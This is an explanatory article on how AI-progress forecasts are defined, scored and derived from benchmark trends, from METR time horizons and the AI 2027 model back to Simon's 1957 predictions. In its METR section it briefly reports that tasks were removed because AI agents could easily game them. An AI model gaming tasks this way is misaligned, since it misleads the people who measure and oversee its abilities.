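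If a chatbot imitated a person perfectly, the four judges could only guess. The chance of at least two guessing wrong would be 11/16, or 69%, so the chatbot would still fail nearly a third of the time. This makes it unclear what "reliably" passing such a test would mean. A chatbot can also give itself away by answering questions that most people couldn't, such as the exact population of Norway. Someone would have to train a model to withhold such answers, and a medal is no longer offered as an incentive to do so.

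The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021 and resolved as "ambiguous" less than five weeks later, presumably because the contest no longer existed. The question on weakly general AI stayed open because it uses the medal only as a standard of difficulty.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, considered Montezuma's Revenge the only test still outstanding, according to Blockchain News. He counted the Turing test as passed, which is generous given how demanding the Loebner final was. But he has a point that no model has yet passed the game test. A company gains little by showing that its newest model can explore 24 rooms of an old Atari game, so the absence of a result may reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability.

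*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, a play-money market based on the Metaculus question, added a requirement that "industry experts" agree. One trader still bet "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased.

### Changes to benchmarks while forecasts are open

In 2023 OpenAI published a framework that rated its models' risks in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. Its o1-preview model was rated medium in one of these areas, persuasion. The organizers of the 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would report a high persuasion rating by the end of the year, and the median forecast was 40%. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so the organizers resolved the question as "N/A" and nobody received a score for it.

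They could have ruled differently. A version of the same question on Metaculus, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, is about whether OpenAI will have reported a high rating as of December 31. It hadn't, so a literal reader would answer "no". The survey's 40% forecast would then get a Brier score of 0.16, and the 15% forecast on Metaculus would get 0.02. As of July 2026, Metaculus still showed the 15% forecast and had not resolved the question.

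The choice also affects what people should have forecast. Someone who suspected OpenAI would drop the category should have lowered her probability if deletion meant "no", but not if it canceled the question. OpenAI defined the levels, rated its own models and could remove a category at any time, so the forecast was partly about the company's reporting policy.

Sources disagree even about the starting ratings. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a review from May 2025, lists o1-preview as medium on cybersecurity and low on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, while Epoch AI lists it as low on cybersecurity and medium on CBRN risks. A forecast that a rating will rise from low to medium makes no sense if the rating was already medium.

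METR has revised its time horizon measurements several times. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or AI agents could easily game the task. In the revised measurements, GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

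A forecast that some system released by the end of August 2025 would reach a three-hour horizon could resolve either way, depending on which version of METR's suite was used. GPT-5, which had the longest horizon of any system METR had measured by then, fell short of three hours on the first version and passed comfortably on the second. The revision also made progress look faster, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because newer systems moved up and older ones moved down. METR has a good case that nothing dramatic changed, since most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but a forecast with a threshold usually resolves on the central estimate.

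In March METR corrected a curve-fitting error, cutting recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A 20% cut would turn 16 hours into 12.8. In November Kinniment and colleagues moved to the next version.

Cotra made her forecast for the end of 2026 before all three changes. If the longest horizon in December were 30 hours on one version and 20 on another, her median of 24 hours would be too low on the first and too high on the second. A forecaster can avoid this by naming the version and asking METR to keep running it, but the old suite can't measure the newest systems well. Or the forecaster can accept METR's best estimate on the day and treat future revisions as part of the uncertainty.

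Some tasks in the November version also have no automatic check. METR had AI models design new evaluations and its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Forecasting results on this kind of work partly means predicting how the graders will judge it.

A benchmark can also change when evaluators run only some of its tasks. RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems, has seven tasks, but the survey's 2025 result of 1.13 came from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI puts the highest possible average across all seven at about 1.82. With five tasks, the maximum could be between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini, but the survey had no results for them. The missing tasks and models make it less certain that the median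 forecast of 1.1 was as accurate as the 1.13 result suggests.

### Faulty problems, extra attempts and unreleased models

Faulty problems lower the maximum score on a benchmark, so a milestone's threshold can be close to that maximum or even above it. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved "no". One reason forecasters gave for doubt was that probably 10% of the problems had errors. If a system gets no credit for those problems, it can score at most 90%, and it has to solve 94% of the sound problems to reach 85%. No system, however capable, could reach a threshold of 92%.

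Forecasters on the same question also noted that the rules forbade tools. A model that can run code may solve problems it would otherwise fail, so "AI scores 85%" is incomplete until the forecaster says which tools are allowed. Cotra tried to settle this in advance when she gave an 80% chance that AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026. She ruled out special training and any supporting software that helped the model more than the existing Claude Plays Pokémon setup did. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), but it took about 112,000 steps. Someone still has to decide how well a typical ten-year-old plays in order to make the comparison. Cotra had AI models do much of the scoring of her predictions, which is convenient, but their reliability as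 judges is uncertain.

The number of attempts allowed can also determine whether a milestone counts as reached. In a recent test on 68 hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two in the benchmark run, which cost roughly $20,000. Across all attempts, it solved five, at a cost of over $220,000. A forecast that AI would solve at least four by that date would be wrong if only the benchmark run counted and right if every attempt did. Neither rule is unreasonable, since someone who wants a single important proof may not mind paying for many failures, while an employer who needs dependable work will mind.

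Rules also differ on whether a model counts if the public can't use it. The mathematical olympiad result of July 2025 was enough for the 2022 tournament's question. In October 2025, Metaculus still had a question open on when a "publicly-available" language model would win gold, with a median forecast of July 19, 2026. The distinction is useful for anyone who cares about access to AI, but for a forecast of what AI companies can do internally, waiting for a public release only adds delay.

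### Panel votes and the LEAP correction

A panel of people, unlike a fixed list of tests, can ignore an obsolete detail. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For its question about AGI, the milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists.

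According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists are given a definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar. Panelists who remember different versions could give different answers about AGI even if they agree about what AI can do.

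The experts' median of 2050 is therefore a forecast of when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI has been reached, which could be years after the technology arrives. This rule also requires a panel to ask. The institute launched LEAP as a three-year survey with rounds planned through 2028, but the AGI question runs to 2100.

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily readers can confuse a forecast of a vote with a forecast of an event. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The institute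 at first reported these figures as the probabilities that the scenarios would occur.

A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, complained that the report had left out the words "best matching". Panelists might choose the rapid scenario because it was the closest of three, even if many of its details hadn't come true. The reader's more serious complaint was that the answers weren't probabilities. If a pollster expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote, that doesn't mean she gives him a 55% chance of winning.

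The difference can be large. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is

pa + (1 − p)b

An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, with a at 90% and b at 15%, expects a share of about 23%. An expert who gives it a 30% chance, with a at 70% and b at 3%, also expects about 23%. Both should give the same answer, even though the second expert considers rapid progress three times as likely.

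The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report and the announcement within weeks. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but we don't know which question the panelists had in mind when they answered, and at least one later said he had misread the question. The dispute concerned one of 18 questions, so it is no reason to dismiss the rest of the survey.

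The institute asked about votes because it wants to track whose predictions turn out to be accurate. It can count votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". A better survey would ask experts for the vote they expect, which the institute could score, and also for their own probability, which readers could use.

### Named judges and preference tests

A forecaster can also leave the decision to one person. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this about a 1% chance by 2030. Bostrom has thought about the subject for decades and can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw in 2022. But his standard might be unusually strict or might change, and he could lose interest or die before the matter is settled. The 1% estimate includes these possibilities, so it isn't quite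 a forecast of whether AGI will exist by 2030.

People can still argue over a question's wording после judges have been named. Traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on results by the end of 2025, disagreed about whether a model that came out after a competition would count if it solved that year's problems without having seen them before. One trader thought it would, because the "technical capability" would exist. Another replied that the decision belonged to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the two AI researchers who had made the original bet. Asking them to rule on such cases before trading began would have avoided some of this disagreement.

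The AI Futures Project uses a preference test for some of its milestones. For coding, the test is roughly whether a leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI. The test doesn't require choosing a benchmark, and it covers the untidy work that benchmarks omit. The company also knows far more about its own work than an outside panel does.

A company could choose to keep its AI over its engineers long before it could do without the engineers. Suppose the engineers alone would produce one unit of work, the AI alone 1.2 units, and the two together five. The company would keep the AI if it had to choose, so the milestone would count as reached, even though losing the engineers would cut output by 76%. The result also depends on habit, because engineers who have built their workflow around AI will do badly if it suddenly disappears.

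Nobody is likely to run the experiment, so someone has to estimate the answer. If the company estimates it, the company is judging its own milestone, as OpenAI did when it announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern". Outside evaluators can help, but they depend on what the company lets them see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, to avoid helping other developers. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had access to that evidence and were still uncertain how to interpret much of it.

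## How is a date derived from a benchmark trend, and where can the derivation fail?

A forecaster who has chosen a threshold can fit a curve to past results and read off the date when the curve reaches the threshold. Most published derivations use one of two curves. Forecasters fit an S-curve to benchmark scores because the scores have a ceiling, and they usually assume that time horizons, which have no ceiling, grow exponentially.

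### S-curves for benchmark scores

The best scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A straight line through those points would pass 100% within two years. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off below its ceiling:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

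where s(t) is the score at time t, L the ceiling, m the date on which the score reaches half the ceiling, and k the steepness. The date on which the score reaches a threshold s* is then

t = m + (1/k) × ln(s* / (L − s*))

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 40% to 70% over the past year, and the threshold is 90%. If the ceiling is 100%, a logistic curve through those two scores reaches the threshold in 13 months. If faulty tasks lower the ceiling to 95%, it takes 17 months, and with a ceiling of 91% it takes 27. With a ceiling of 90% or less, the curve never reaches the threshold.

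Past scores rarely reveal the ceiling of an S-curve until progress has begun to level off. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal found that an S-curve fitted freely to scores on RE-Bench, the AI research engineering benchmark, suggested that AI was already close to the maximum, which titotal did not believe. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that any ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 gave much the same date. But all of those values are above their threshold of 1.5, and titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach it.

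The S shape itself seems reasonable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that a simple S-curve of score against computing power closely matched a more flexible curve on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

### Exponential growth in time horizons

If a time horizon doubles every D months, a system that starts at h₀ has a horizon of h₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. To reach a target H, it needs

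months = D × log₂(H / h₀)

An 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours must grow 54-fold, or double about 5.7 times, to reach a target of 167 hours, about a working month. This takes 21 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 40 months if it doubles every seven. The faster rate equals tenfold growth a year, the pace that *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reported early in 2026. The seven-month doubling time was METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

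| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Months at 3.6 each | Months at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.7 | 21 | 40 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 34 | 65 |
| Three years | 10.9 | 39 | 76 |
| Ten years | 12.7 | 46 | 89 |

An error in the doubling time usually shifts the forecast date the most, because it affects every doubling. If the doubling time is twice what the forecaster assumed, the wait is twice as long, whereas doubling the required horizon adds only one doubling time to the wait. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by 6 months at the faster pace and 11 at the slower.

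However, forecasters can disagree about the target by much more than a factor of three. In the *AI 2027* timelines model, Jurkovic thought an 80% horizon of a month and a half would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Lifland required ten years. These targets are 6.3 doublings apart, or between 23 and 44 months. The two forecasters disagree about how well METR's tidy tasks represent a software engineer's work, so measuring AI systems more carefully cannot settle the disagreement.

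Kokotajlo changed both assumptions in early 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut his required horizon from three years to one. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. In the simple formula, starting from 3.1 hours, the new doubling time brings the date forward by 16 months and the new target by another 6. His median for the automation of coding moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His model is more complicated than the formula, and he updated some other inputs too.

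### How fast are time horizons doubling?

METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. In the worked example, these would put a one-month horizon 37, 25 or 17 months away. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether the recent, faster pace will continue.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability, including METR's 50% time horizon, and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best predictions came from two separate trends, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several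 other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration.

The speedup may be temporary. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but noted that a single jump when o3 came out could explain the faster rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many of the gains, took up a large share of spending on computing power. Companies can't scale it up as quickly after that.

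Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, fell on June 6, 2025. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The longest horizon METR had measured was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes in August, so the ceiling would be between three and five hours. METR added Opus 4.6 to its results eleven days after the date on the paper, and the lower end of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

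That curve was wrong, but Ge and colleagues had not offered it as a firm forecast, and its failure does not refute their underlying argument. They suggest that overall ability is the product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. Growth can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the last one levels off. In their two-part model, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, but reasoning would not reach its own until June 2026. Extending the exponential therefore assumes further breakthroughs. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities.

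METR avoids fitting S-curves to time horizons because growth has shown no sign of slowing. When all the data come from the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences between data points can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Even the starting value has become uncertain, because the best systems now solve most of METR's longest tasks. Cotra reported that in early 2026 METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. Moving from one end of that interval to the other shifts any derived date by 13 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more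 in its January suite and estimated the rest.

For stronger models, forecasters have had to infer the horizon from other benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used an Anthropic index to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. METR's longest task was 30 hours. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed many benchmarks on a common scale and extended the trend by three years. This implied a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

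### When each doubling is faster than the last

The *AI 2027* timelines model gave 45% of its weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

months = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9 and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the system in the worked example reaches a one-month horizon in 16 months instead of 21, and a ten-year horizon in 27 months instead of 46. The choice between these targets therefore moves the date by 11 months instead of 25. As the number of doublings, n, grows, the total time approaches D / (1 − r), here 36 months, when the time horizon becomes infinite.

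titotal thought this a strange curve to choose. The date on which it reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage. In *AI 2027*'s version the first doubling took 4.5 months, so infinity came after 45 months whether AI started with a horizon of 15 minutes or a nanosecond. A Reddit user tried a starting value of 15 nanoseconds in the published simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% shrinkage without allowing for any uncertainty about it.

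The past data couldn't justify the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit closely. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

Another problem was that the model assumed AI's contribution to AI research was growing, which made even the "exponential" version faster than exponential. When titotal ran the model backward, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

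The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The backward run had exposed a bug. In the model, AI multiplied the speed of research by a factor that rose from 1.1 to 8.5, and the code interpolated between those values. Lifland had meant it to interpolate between 0.1 and 7.5, the amounts above 1, and then add the 1 back. Halfway through, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 when it should have given 1.87. Fixing this moved the median date by about nine months. Together, this fix, corrections from another critic and some the forecasters found themselves moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

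That is a large change for a model that many readers had taken as support for a 2027 date. The forecasters called the change normal in a young field and argued that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

They replied to the nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. This is a fair answer, but it means the two inputs can't be chosen separately, even though the original model allowed it. They agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the data.

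They still allowed for superexponential growth, and Lifland came to think that 45% had been too low. His main argument was that a time horizon measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. He also argued that long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. Going from a thousand years to two thousand should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two.

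The first argument shows only that the curve must bend upward somewhere, if such an AI is possible. The date depends on whether it bends between a few hours and a few years. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and thought his formula was too aggressive at shorter ones. titotal doubted the second argument because AI learns from examples, and the internet has far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

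AI that speeds up AI research is a separate reason to expect acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) noted that if the recent speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive. The Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic improvements.

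In the original version, the forecaster chose the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The forecaster also estimated how much more effective compute AI companies would need for the next doubling of the horizon, and whether later doublings would need less. (In Lifland's median case, each needed 8% less than the last.) These choices determined the total effective compute required. The model then simulated the growth of effective compute, including the help that AI gives to AI research, to find when effective compute would reach that total.

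Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about superexponential growth, which can make their dates differ vastly. The project therefore added revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) as two other ways to set the requirement. Each forecaster now assigns weights to the three methods.

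The project prefers uplift, and offers a simple version that needs no simulation. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the part above 1 is assumed to grow exponentially:

months = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is today's uplift, U* the uplift of an Automated Coder and D the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months. This makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows what the date depends on.

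| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The method's main advantage is that the target now matters little, but the forecaster has to know today's uplift, and the evidence on that conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic employees put their own uplift at 4 on average, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, though they may well overestimate it. Lifland and colleagues replied, correctly, that a steady bias would not affect the doubling time, but it would still affect the starting value.

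All three methods gave similar dates, which the project took as a somewhat encouraging sign. It would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder still differed considerably. Assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

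By November the project estimated, from METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model's probability of a speedup that large by then had been less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's August settings.

### How past extrapolations turned out

A forecaster can test a method on old data by hiding the later results and trying to predict them. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods this way on 38 language models and six benchmarks. The simplest methods predicted a model's score directly from its release date or the computing power used to train it, as David Owen had done in 2024. The others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used an S-curve to convert it into a score. These measures included a single number summarizing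 performance on several benchmarks and the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers.

| Method | Typical error on the best models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Release date → benchmark summary → score | 8.2 |
| Release date → Arena rating → score | 9.5 |
| Computing power → benchmark summary → score | 10.5 |
| Computing power → score | 11.9 |
| Release date → score | 12.5 |
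| Computing power → Arena rating → score | 19.7 |

The ranking rests on few data points because only record-setting models counted. Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast scores for January 2026, since developers no longer published the computing power behind most leading models. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. They warned that this forecast might be too low because it ignored the gains from longer reasoning.

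The forecast was 6 points too high, as the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. The method did about as well as the median human forecaster in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, and somewhat better than a forecast of no change from o3's score. One possible reason for the miss is that the S-curve had a ceiling of 100%, although some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. On RE-Bench, the method's forecast of 0.73 was too low, as the best reported result for 2025 was 1.13, but that forecast was for agents with little tuning.

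Time horizons have surprised forecasters in both directions. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Redwood Research had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and Redwood came to consider AGI before 2029 substantially less likely.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast was too slow. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. She started from the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her result depended mainly on which years she used. Starting from five hours, twelve months of growth at the trend since 2019 gives 18 hours. On METR's figures from before the January revision, the trend since 2023 gives 23 hours and the trend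 since 2024 gives 51. The last figure is above her 80th percentile, so she had given less than a 20% chance that the most recent trend would simply continue.

Cotra changed her mind by March, partly because Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after the previous record holder. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though these projects had unusually precise specifications. She also began to doubt that the measure would remain meaningful. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but a team can divide most year-long software projects into shorter pieces. If AI agents can do the same, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because someone has to keep the whole project in mind.

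Internal data from AI companies point toward later dates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own staff's real work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make their horizons look too short. If the true gap were 33-fold and stayed constant, AI would reach any given horizon on real work five doublings later than on the benchmark, which is 18 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, and the delay will keep growing if that continues.

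## How accurate were dated AI predictions before 2015?

Forecasters in the 1950s based their predictions on a handful of working programs and had no benchmark trend to extend. The best known of them expected human-level machines, which did not appear by the dates they predicted.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the most famous of these predictions. Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, that the two had written together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that four developments would occur within ten years, by 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage along with Simon's evidence. He cited a program that found proofs of theorems, one that learned to tell the letter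 O from the letter A, one that played checkers fairly well, and a few others, but admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

- **A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it.** IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This took 40 years instead of ten, a pace multiplier of 0.25. A pedant could still object that Deep Blue won a match and not the title.
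- **A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem.** In 1976 two mathematicians proved the four-color theorem with a computer checking the cases. In 1996 a program found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The prediction came true 9 or 29 years late, depending on how much of the work the computer had to do.
- **A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value.** In the same speech, Simon reported that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a "competent judge" found the results aesthetically interesting. A generous grader could have counted this almost at once. A stricter one might have waited for David Cope's programs, decades later.
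- **Most theories in psychology will be computer programs.** Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording, which also allows "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Even with that loophole, most theories of personality or social behavior have never taken this form.

Simon attached no probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier or log score for him. The chess and psychology predictions clearly missed their deadlines. The other two depend on the grader's judgment, although no reasonable grader would say that a computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967.

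Some colleagues immediately objected to Simon and Newell's predictions. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote in *Letter to the Editor* (Bellman, 1958) that would-be prophets should follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. In their reply, also titled *Letter to the Editor* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon and Newell summarized his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon still defended the predictions in a 1998 email, preserved in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, where he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a point about the direction of progress, but the predictions also included a deadline.

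### Early dates for human-level machines

The chess prediction had a recognizable outcome, but predictions of human-level AI were vaguer, and later writers have often quoted them out of context. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed early forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and went back to many of the original texts. The table includes the mathematician I. J. Good, who gave more dates than anyone else.

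| Forecast | Expected achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | By 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest scientific problems | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | Probably by 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
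| Good, 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon's 1960 forecast was about human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people would keep a comparative advantage somewhere even if machines did every job better, as long as machine time was scarce. Simon's forecast was about what machines could technically do by 1980, and that date was far too early.

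Minsky, another founder of the field, is harder to assess. In 1961 he wrote only that machines "may" surpass people within his lifetime, which no outcome could contradict. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. That quotation is a poor basis for judging his accuracy, because he vehemently denied saying it and the article had other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing."

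In 1962, Good guessed 1978, which was 16 years away. In 1970, the middle of his range was 1994, which was 24 years away. His predicted date had moved two years later for every year that passed.

### How widespread was the optimism?

Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973, but finds that prominent people resisted it throughout. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

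The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, published it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* puts the median answer at 50 years, or 2022. It also notes that 63 people answered the question, while a large collection of published forecasts had only 11 others from before 1980.

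A typical researcher in 1972 was therefore much more cautious than Simon or Good had been. Researchers may have been less cautious in 1960, since the poll came near the end of the hype and some had probably learned from earlier disappointments. The respondents weren't especially accurate either. Nearly 60% chose a period that had ended by 2022, and few people would say that AI had reached adult human intelligence by then. The rest chose "more than 50 years", which has no upper limit and so is almost impossible to disprove. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. Michie wrote that forecasting the rate of progress lacked an "objective basis".

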